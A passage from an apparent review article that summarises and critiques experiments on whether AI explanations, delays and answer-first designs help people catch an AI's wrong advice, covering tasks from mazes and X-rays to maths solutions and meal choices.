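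Other participants read the path as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". This gave them the same information, but they had to trace it onto the maze one word at a time. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path, and the researchers found no difference between written directions and advice without an explanation. These directions were the only explanations in words in the five experiments.

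The researchers also made the mistake obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The result covers only about 45 decisions, but it suggests that people rarely follow advice when they can plainly see it is wrong. The colouring is less useful as a design, because a system that could mark its own mistake could usually correct the answer instead.

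The account also predicts that people will check more when a right answer is worth more. In one experiment, the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, and people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. Someone who checked perfectly instead of always following the AI would earn an average of about 12 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only a quarter of a cent more at the lower one. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate, as predicted. By the same reasoning, people should check less as an AI becomes more accurate, and so catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

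In the last experiment, people could solve a maze with advice alone for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. People therefore seem to value explanations roughly by how much work they save.

These conditions favoured explanations, because the drawn path always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such obvious mistake. People also practised with feedback first, and some said they enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check.

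### Hard to do and hard to judge

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite pattern. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against that prediction. The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI.

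On easy biographies, people accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw highlights. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder (p = 0.039 for the interaction with difficulty), and on the hardest ones people accepted slightly more wrong predictions with highlights than without. The researchers had expected highlights not to affect easy decisions.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "hard" means something different in each. A hard maze is large and takes a long time to solve, but a path through a wall is wrong in a maze of any size. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one occupation seems plausible. Suppose a biography describes someone who treats patients and teaches at a medical school. Highlighting "patients" shows why the AI chose "physician", but the reader still has to decide whether "professor" is better. Zhang and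 colleagues make the same distinction, and suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

Their title slightly overstates the point, though. People can check a path through a maze without knowing the right exit, because they know that paths can't cross walls. People need some standard for judging the explanation, and knowing the answer is only one.

This distinction doesn't explain why highlights helped with easy biographies. An explanation saves little work when a decision is easy, and drawn paths made no detectable difference in small mazes. Perhaps some people skimmed the biographies, and an oddly chosen highlight made them look again. Or the benefit may not be real. Zhang and colleagues also compared each group's answers with those people gave without AI. The AI's wrong predictions drew both groups towards the wrong profession, and the researchers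 could not detect a difference in the size of this effect, even for easy biographies.

The cost-benefit account is also rather flexible. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because one task was too easy and the explanations in another were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible. But if either an easy task or a complicated explanation can be the reason explanations fail to help, the account can't be properly tested without measuring effort separately.

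### Explaining pictures and arguments in words

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in words on visual puzzles and logic questions. They have since revised the paper and renamed it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which fits the results better because explanations seemed to help people catch errors on one of the tasks.

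For the visual puzzles, 100 university students each attempted ten problems, choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight options. One group worked alone, and the other four each had a different kind of AI help. For the logic questions, 80 students, all with AI help, each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of the ten items.

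| Task and type of help | Right advice that students followed | Recovery rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, bare advice | Shown as a graph | Shown as a graph | 53.5% |
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, bare advice | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
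| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students with explanations had the lowest recovery rate of any group with AI help. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They may also have little to do with the explanations, because the groups did not all see mistakes from the same AI. The explained advice came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving model, and the bare advice came from a mixture of the two. Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six of them.

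Probabilities also show students the AI's second choice, which may be right when its first is wrong. A student who doubts the recommendation can then consider that alternative. An explanation that supports only one option doesn't suggest another.

Explanations in ordinary language improved error-catching most clearly on the logic questions. Students recovered from 38 of 80 wrong recommendations with an AI explanation and 22 of 80 with advice alone. With explanations, they also followed far more of the right recommendations. Treating every response as independent gives a rough range of 5 to 35 percentage points for the gain in recovery. The true uncertainty is larger because each student gave four of these responses and the AI got only four questions wrong.

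The published test doesn't settle the matter. Cohen and colleagues report the same statistic (H = 22.30) for differences in recovery and for differences in accuracy. Two different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same value, so one is probably a mistake. Someone with the original data could easily check.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may suit logic questions because the questions are also in words. Readers of an explanation of a visual puzzle have to match each phrase to the shapes it describes, much as people had to trace the written directions through a maze.

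Another possible reason is that the AI models received different instructions. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the answer it chose. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on all four options, so even when it recommended a wrong option, the student could read its comment on the right one. Reading that comment may have helped at least as much as the match between words and task, but the experiments can't separate the two effects.

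In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared verbal and visual explanations more directly, using chest X-rays. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI suggested one finding for each image and was right 70% of the time. Each participant read 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with an explanation in words added, and 20 with both.

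Text explanations increased overreliance, but adding a heatmap reduced this effect. The combination was the most useful format overall. This may be because the text names a sign of disease and the heatmap shows a doctor where on the X-ray to look for it.

Three experienced radiologists also rated how factually accurate each explanation was. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and gave poor explanations. The explanations helped participants notice the error, and participants did better with them than with the suggestion alone. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung's air sacs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. Participants who saw those explanations were more likely to agree with the AI.

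Kayser and colleagues found more generally that factually accurate explanations misled people when the AI was wrong. A true description of a scan can make a wrong diagnosis sound reasonable, and the doctor won't find the mistake by checking the description. Making explanations more accurate could therefore make an AI's remaining errors harder to catch, unless its diagnoses improve too.

### Arguments and evidence against the answer

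If an explanation supports only the AI's answer, the reader has to come up with any objections. In *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried including objections in the explanation. They gave people answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but usually couldn't solve the problems.

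Five groups of 25 people took part. Each person judged whether eight answers were right, and four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw reasons for each answer, and a third saw reasons both for and against it. The fourth group saw a reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates while working towards an answer, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

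| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 0.16 |
| Reasons for it | 74.0% | 42.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every explanation format than with the answer alone, as measured by d′ calculated from the acceptance rates. d′ was slightly higher for full traces than for reasons for and against. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only reasons for and against truly improved people's ability to tell right answers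 from wrong ones.

Giving reasons both for and against an answer raised d′ without making people more willing to accept answers in general. The threshold c was −0.18 when people saw the answer alone and −0.19 when they saw reasons on both sides, but −0.42 when they saw only reasons in favour. That is why people who saw both sides rejected the most wrong answers.

Still, the experiment was small, and the gain of 7 percentage points in rejecting wrong answers has a rough 95% interval from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 21. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these figures. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that arguments on both sides help people catch errors.

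The arguments against an answer also didn't have to be based on a real flaw. The argument against one correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who knows some calculus can check for that mistake, but one who doesn't may only become more doubtful. That doubt would help when the answer is wrong but hurt when it is right.

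Reasoning traces that people found unhelpful may also have warned them that an answer was wrong. Participants said that 43.5% of the traces didn't help them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 36% of the answers that came with these traces, compared with 87% when they found the trace helpful. They were also more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% compared with 55.8%), because most of those answers were wrong. The model's reasoning may have been more confusing when its answer was wrong. If so, summarising the reasoning could remove a useful clue.

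Evidence can also give people grounds for rejecting an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which were wrong. They could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group got no explanation, another got reasons for the verdict, and a third was told why the system was certain or uncertain.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
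|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 64.5% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The researchers found no significant difference in how often the three groups used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. They concluded that access to evidence let people assess the AI successfully with or without explanations. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Kim and colleagues gave only some participants links to sources, and those participants caught more errors.

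The task may also have made errors easier to reject. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without deciding what the right one was. Many everyday decisions don't allow time for more research.

People read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% with one. Yet those who read less caught about as many errors. This is encouraging if the explanation summarises the evidence accurately, but fewer people will notice if it leaves out an important document.

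### Finding the faulty step

Sometimes the explanation contains the mistake and people need to find it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked on screen. They analysed responses from 125 undergraduates, who each checked ten solutions to school maths problems and tried to identify the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. The researchers used solutions with known errors, such as miscalculations, missing steps and mistaken unit conversions.

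| How students saw the reasoning | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text with coloured highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged, so an interface could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. How often students found the faulty step is much better evidence, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a suspicious student would still have to pick the right one.

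In Zhou and colleagues' study, students were significantly better at locating errors with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. They took no longer, spending about a minute on each solution in every group. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall statistic (H = 13.12) for judging solutions, locating errors and time taken, which is almost certainly a mistake, but their separate comparisons with plain text have different statistics.

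Every group saw the reasoning along with the answer, so the experiment shows that layout matters but can't show whether explanations beat bare advice. The students also knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and even with plain text they found about two thirds of the faulty steps. By contrast, people using Theta accepted about seven in ten wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but many of these people could probably have found the contradictions if asked to look for them.

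### What the successful explanations have in common

Explanations seem to help when a wrong answer leaves a mistake in the explanation that the reader can easily recognise. In a maze, the reader can see the path cross a wall. In a maths solution, they can redo one step without solving the whole problem. With the logic questions, they could compare what the AI wrote about its recommended option with what it wrote about the others.

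This fits many of the failures. GPT-4o's reasons for predicting that a student would pass could be sensible even if the student failed. Only readers who knew the depth of the water could spot the mistake about diving at Port Royal. Anyone could find the mistake in the written directions through a maze, but finding it took too much work.

Other failures don't fit so well. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment could check the charts against the CV on the same page, and those in Chen and colleagues' experiment had just studied a guide to good praise. Both groups still resisted wrong advice less when they saw explanations.

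Perhaps these people had too little reason to check, as the cost-benefit account would suggest. That would explain why the explanations didn't help, but to explain the harm, we also have to assume that an explanation can persuade people or make checking seem unnecessary.

Mazes may be unusual because the explanation, a line or a list of directions, isn't very persuasive. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that written directions increased overreliance, even though people got little use from them. A fluent paragraph can make an error easier to find, but it can also give people reasons to stop looking.

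Most of this pattern comes from looking back at the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that drawn paths would help most in large mazes, but nobody made a similar prediction about the logic questions. Researchers could test the idea by timing one group answering questions alone and another checking an AI's explanations of wrong answers. If the idea is right, explanations should help a third group catch the most errors on questions where checking saves the most time.

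## Does it help to hold back only the explanation?

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation appeared together with the advice. An interface could instead show the answer first and the reasons later. That might give people time to form their own view before they read the reasons, but they would already have seen the answer. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film details, wrong answers made most people unwilling to say they didn't know, even when the answers came with hardly any reasons.

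### Five kinds of delay

"Delaying" an explanation can mean several different things, and they could affect error-catching in different ways.

| When the explanation appears | What this could change |
|---|---|
| A few seconds after the answer | The user has a moment to think about the answer on its own |
| After the user has responded to the advice | The user can reconsider a decision they made without the reasons |
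| When the user asks for it | Only users who want the reasons see them |
| Only when the user's trust is low, or only when it is high | Some recommendations come with reasons and others don't |
| After the final decision | The user may treat later recommendations differently |

The smallest change is to show the explanation a few seconds after the advice. Many users will probably just wait for it, which leaves them in much the same position as someone who saw both at once. If users do think during the pause, they may catch more errors because they had time to think, not because they saw the explanation later.

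An explanation shown after users have responded to the advice can lead them to reject advice they had accepted or accept advice they had rejected. Suppose they have rejected 30 of 100 wrong recommendations. After reading the explanations, they might notice the mistake in 10 of the 70 they had accepted, but change their minds and accept 10 of the 30 they had rejected. The rejection rate would still be 30%, even though 20 decisions had changed. People may also want to stick to an answer they have just recorded, which would make both kinds of change less common.

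The effect of an on-demand explanation depends on who asks for it. People who already believe a wrong answer have little reason to look for more information, so those who most need to check may be the least likely to do so. People who doubt the answer are more likely to ask, and a fluent explanation might remove a justified doubt. But people who never open the explanation can't be persuaded by it.

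Showing explanations only at certain levels of trust changes which recommendations are explained, but not necessarily when the explanation appears. It can still appear together with the advice.

An explanation that comes after the user's final decision can't prevent a mistake in that decision unless the user can reverse it. It might teach the user what the AI's mistakes look like, but only if the user also finds out which recommendations were mistaken.

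### Instant, delayed and on-demand reasoning

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, come closest to directly comparing these formats for written explanations. They recruited 68 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each person typed in six factual questions the researchers supplied, read a language model's yes/no answer and its step-by-step reasoning, and then accepted or rejected the answer.

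One group saw the reasoning together with the answer. A second saw the reasoning after a brief pause, with longer pauses for longer reasoning. The third had to press a button to see it.

| | Instant | Delayed | On-demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people accepted | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.66 | 5.60 | 5.59 |
| Trust in the answer (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.91 | 4.03 |

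The format had no significant effect on any of these measures, but the groups were small, with about 23 people in each if they were equal in size. Compared with instant reasoning, the rough 95% interval for the difference in acceptance runs from 2 points lower to 14 points higher for delayed reasoning, and from 11 points lower to 9 points higher for on-demand reasoning. The experiment therefore can't rule out a fairly large effect of timing on acceptance.

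The content of the reasoning had a clearer effect. The researchers put a flaw in the reasoning for half of each person's questions. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. The researchers also varied the last sentence of the reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed confidence, 84% when it expressed doubt, and 91% when it was left out.

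What these figures mean for error-catching depends on whether the answers themselves were wrong. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answers no. In the flawed reasoning, Miami is first in California, then on the Atlantic and therefore not on the West Coast. A reader who notices the mistake has good reason to distrust the reasoning, but would be wrong to reject the answer.

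Sun and colleagues describe flaws in the reasoning but no wrong answers. They took the questions from a public fact-checking dataset and wrote the sound reasoning to match the dataset's answers. All the answers people saw seem to have been right. If so, the experiment measured underreliance, and the delayed group did best because it rejected the fewest right answers. If some answers were wrong, the published figures combine the results for right and wrong answers. Either way, the figures don't show whether a delay helps people reject wrong advice.

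The experiment also had no group that received advice without reasoning, so it couldn't test the claim in the paper's discussion that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did. People in the on-demand group could leave the reasoning closed, but the paper doesn't report how often they opened it, so we can't tell whether their experience was closer to the instant group's or to getting advice alone.

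Many participants commented that they used the reasoning to check the answer, and some asked for a short summary that they could expand. These comments show that people like to control how much they read. They are weaker evidence about whether people catch errors, because people can believe they are checking carefully and still miss mistakes.

### Explanations after a response to the advice

A staged reveal delays the explanation longer, until people have responded to the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes a small experiment with this design, in which 27 master's students each saw up to 16 visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the students chose an answer alone, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was in words for one block of puzzles and a heatmap for the other.

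The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues also analyzed 206 decisions, looking at right and wrong advice separately. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Students' right answers | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
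|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 33 of 98 (33.7%) | 33 of 98 (33.7%) |
| When the AI was right | 70 of 108 (64.8%) | 67 of 108 (62.0%) |

The late explanation did not change the number of recovered errors. Some students may still have changed their minds, with those who found the right answer balancing those who gave it up. The test of whether explanations had different effects on right and wrong advice was imprecise. The odds ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.37 to 1.86), so there could be a sizeable difference in either direction. These results combine the verbal explanations with the heatmaps, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two.

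Each block ended once a student's first answer differed from the AI's on four puzzles, and the 206 decisions appear to be these disagreements. The analysis therefore can't show whether a late explanation helps people notice a mistake they share with the AI.

The design isolates the effect of a late explanation well, because each student had answered the same puzzle with the same advice just before seeing the explanation. Differences between students or puzzles therefore can't account for any change. But no student saw the advice and the explanation together. An immediate explanation reaches people before they have decided whether to accept the advice, so it could easily have a stronger effect, good or bad.

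In the paper's larger puzzle experiment, students saw an explanation at the same time as the advice. They recovered from 16.2% of wrong recommendations, about half the rate in the staged experiment. This result doesn't fill the gap, because the lower rate may have nothing to do with when the explanation appeared. Students in the larger experiment gave no first answer of their own, and their puzzles were harder because the researchers drew partly on ones that most of the 27 students had got wrong. Without AI, people solved 24.6% of the puzzles in the larger experiment, compared with 37.0% in the staged one.

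### Explanations that people have to open

People can be less likely to accept advice when they have to ask for the explanation than when it is always visible. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) showed 44 people short first-person videos and asked them to imagine being the person whose view they saw. After each video, a simulated smartwatch recommended a next action on a device, such as opening a running playlist, and participants accepted or dismissed it.

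Each participant saw ten recommendations in each of four formats. One format had no explanation, another always showed a written explanation, and a third always showed a compact explanation listing the person's supposed goal, activity, location and the object they were using. The fourth showed the compact explanation automatically when the AI's confidence was low, and otherwise hid it behind a button.

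People accepted recommendations about 7 percentage points more often when the compact explanation was always visible than when there was no explanation. Almost all of this increase disappeared when the explanation was sometimes hidden. Always showing the written explanation barely changed acceptance, but people took about 4.6 seconds longer to respond than with no explanation.

Wang and colleagues don't separate good recommendations from bad ones, so hiding the explanation may have kept people from being persuaded to accept poor suggestions or led them to dismiss useful ones. The task also had no right answer in the usual sense, since participants judged whether a recommendation suited the person in the video.

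Thirty of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort of using the format with the button, though 15 found it quick and easy. An on-demand explanation can expose an error only to people who open it. Smartwatches are an extreme case, but people often don't open optional information on larger screens either. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never clicked on a source.

### How people feel about the timing

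Some of the larger experiments on timing measured people's impressions. *When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) compared earlier explanations, later explanations and both together, with 303 people and an AI that was either biased or unbiased. Earlier explanations seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and later ones seemed preferable when it wasn't. People who saw both tended to report better "trust calibration", meaning they felt their trust matched what the AI deserved.

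The other outcomes were how well people felt they understood the system and how satisfied they were with it. All of these are self-reports, so they don't show which timing helps people catch errors.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that timing affected how competent and independent people felt but had no clear effect on their accuracy or learning. However, the delayed format held back the recommendation as well as the explanation.

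### Explanations only when trust is low

A system could also hold back its explanations until the user seems to need them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this on members of the public who answered school science questions and on doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

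These ratings predicted whether the doctors would follow the next recommendation. When their trust was high, they switched to 26% of the wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then compared people who never saw explanations, people who always saw them, and people who saw them only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which gave three or four sentences in support of the AI's answer. At moments of low trust, people who got selective explanations had 13 to 31% less underreliance than people who never got explanations, depending on the task and on how well the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Their final answers were also more accurate.

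Always showing explanations was less useful. It lowered the doctors' accuracy, and in one version of the science task it made people with low trust reject more right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations saw so many misleading ones that they stopped trusting explanations.

The selective explanations were meant to make distrustful people accept more good advice, and they seem to have done that. It is less clear whether they helped people catch errors, because the main analysis counts wrong advice only as part of a combined score that adds the rates of overreliance and underreliance. That score improved, but it could have done so even if people caught fewer errors, as long as underreliance fell by more than overreliance rose.

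People in the selective group saw any explanation at the same time as the advice, so this isn't evidence for delaying an explanation within a decision either. They also had to wait 15 seconds before they could give a final answer, so the benefit may partly come from having more time to think.

Comparing the two groups at moments of low trust has another problem. Until a person's trust first falls, someone in the selective group has the same experience as someone who never gets explanations, so the groups are comparable at that point. After that, the explanations can affect whose trust recovers and whose stays low, so later moments of low trust may involve different kinds of people in each group.

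In another experiment, the researchers did the reverse and intervened when trust was above 8. The explanation gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, instead of supporting it. At these moments, people who saw the explanation overrelied on the AI 10 to 23% less than people who saw none. This is better evidence that an explanation can protect people from wrong advice, but the experiment changed the explanation's content as well as its timing. Like the arguments on both sides in Palod and colleagues' study, these explanations gave people objections they might not have thought of themselves.

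Making people wait also helped, even without an explanation. In one version of the science task, people whose trust was above 8 had to look at the advice for 10 seconds before giving a final answer. They followed fewer wrong recommendations and became more accurate. If people improve when an explanation is delayed, the delay alone could therefore be the cause.

Using trust in this way would be difficult outside an experiment. Participants rated their trust after every problem and always learned whether the AI had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from how people behaved during the task, but couldn't do so accurately enough to know when to step in.

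### Revealing an explanation in steps

Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared bare advice, an immediate explanation and a gradual one on the same items, with separate results for wrong advice. The explanations were highlighted words instead of ordinary language. Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was wrong about 10 of the items.

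For some items, people saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence. For others, they also saw coloured highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict, either all at once or three at a time as they clicked a button. The highlights revealed by clicking started with the most influential words and stopped at 24 words.

| | Bare advice | All highlights at once | Highlights in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
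| Wrong advice that people rejected | 39.3% | 38.6% | 41.4% |
| Right advice that people accepted | 91.4% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Median time looking at the advice | 2.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 7.8 seconds |

Rejection rates differed very little, but the rates at which people changed their minds differed more. By the published counts, people whose first answer conflicted with a wrong verdict switched to the AI's answer about 46% of the time when all the highlights appeared at once and about 35% of the time when they appeared in steps. The rejection rates are closer together because more people in the stepwise version had already made the same mistake as the AI in their first answer. That must be chance, since they hadn't yet seen any advice.

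The gap in switching could also be due to chance. Yao's model gives an odds ratio of 0.71 for switching to wrong advice with gradual rather than immediate highlights, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.27. People's confidence rose most with gradual highlights, by about 10 points out of 100, compared with 8 for immediate highlights and 5 for advice alone.

Yao's participants also judged some items twice without any AI advice, and changed only 3.1% of those answers. Cohen and colleagues' experiment had no group that got a third chance to answer without an explanation, but if people rarely change their answers without new information, that omission probably matters little.

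Even if gradual highlights do help, the reason may be the extra time they take rather than the order in which people see them. People spent almost twice as long on the advice when they had to reveal the highlights in steps. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, a wait alone seems to have reduced overreliance. Yao suggests comparing gradual highlights with a version that shows them all at once but makes people wait equally long. The same comparison would work for written explanations, ideally with a third group that gets the advice without an explanation and has the same wait.

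## Does it help to make people answer first?

An interface can also withhold both the recommendation and the explanation until the user has considered the question alone, for example by using a two-step workflow.

The main argument for making people answer first is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information we receive and adjust from there. Someone who reads "more than two thirds" before thinking about Brazil's share of South America's population may start from two thirds and revise it only a little, when they might have guessed a half on their own.

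Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with people in Spain who judged whether defendants were guilty. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read witness testimonies about three cases. In the third case, a supposed AI gave an assessment that contradicted the testimonies. Wrong assessments made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw the assessment before judging the case themselves. This fits anchoring, but it is weaker evidence that answering first is a remedy, because a judgement someone makes before seeing advice is unaided, and the advice may still change their mind later.

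In practice, people often see the advice before making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that assesses how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Anchoring could contribute to the low rate of disagreement, but so could officials' fear of being blamed if they overrule a warning.

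Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer. But Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, points out that people may become committed to their first answer and reject advice that would have corrected it. If so, they would catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its good advice.

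### A wait, a first answer or a button

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed an idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. They call these cognitive forcing functions.

The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recommended both choices. It was right about which ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the one with the most carbohydrate and picked another. Its explanations gave estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste.

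Each person used two of several formats. Some formats showed the advice and its explanation immediately. In the others, before seeing them, people had to wait 30 seconds, make their own choice, or press a button.

| Ingredient people chose when the AI was wrong | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| The right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
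| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Delaying the advice raised the rejection rate from 36% to 52% and the recovery rate from 8% to 27%. These changes are larger than any effect of explanations in the experiments with Theta and used cars. But people who got delayed advice still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI.

The benefit was smaller for the whole decision, which included the replacement. People followed the AI's complete wrong recommendation 30% of the time when it appeared immediately and 26% when it appeared later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They made the best complete choice 3% of the time with the immediate recommendation and 9% with the later one, compared with 18% without AI.

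Delaying the advice did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with delayed advice and 56% with immediate advice. Since they caught more errors, they must have followed correct advice less often. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they accepted about 67% of the correct advice instead of 72%. On those figures, d′ rose from about 0.22 to 0.49 and the threshold c moved from −0.47 to −0.20, so people seem to have become both better at telling correct advice from wrong advice and less ready to agree with the AI.

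This experiment is often cited as evidence for answering first, but its main results combine all three kinds of delay. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds. Some people may also have avoided the AI's errors because they never pressed the button to see its advice.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who received advice could see an explanation with it. Delaying advice without an explanation might have worked just as well.

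### The cost to users

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to rate each format from 1 to 5. People found the delayed formats more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them frequently (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference was not statistically significant. People tended to do best on the AI's errors with the formats they liked and trusted least.

Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Buçinca thinks participants disliked the delays. It also quotes another researcher, Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such designs but consumers to abandon them. The ratings suggest the dislike was fairly mild, though people may be more patient in a paid 15-minute experiment than when they use a chatbot every day.

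The researchers also measured people's "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. People who scored high liked the delayed formats less than the immediate ones (3.44 versus 3.75), while people who scored low showed no clear preference.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the delays mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, but the evidence that this group benefited much more is weak. The conclusion holds for complete decisions, where these people went from 2% to 11% right when the AI was wrong, and the others went from 3% to 6%. For the ingredient alone, the recovery rate rose substantially in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

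### What people learn from each arrangement

If answering first makes people study the AI's explanation more closely, they should also learn more from it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, first without help, then with help, and then without it again.

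The researchers scored improvement on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means reaching a perfect score. In each experiment, they compared the AI's help with just telling people whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards, right/wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
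| First answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

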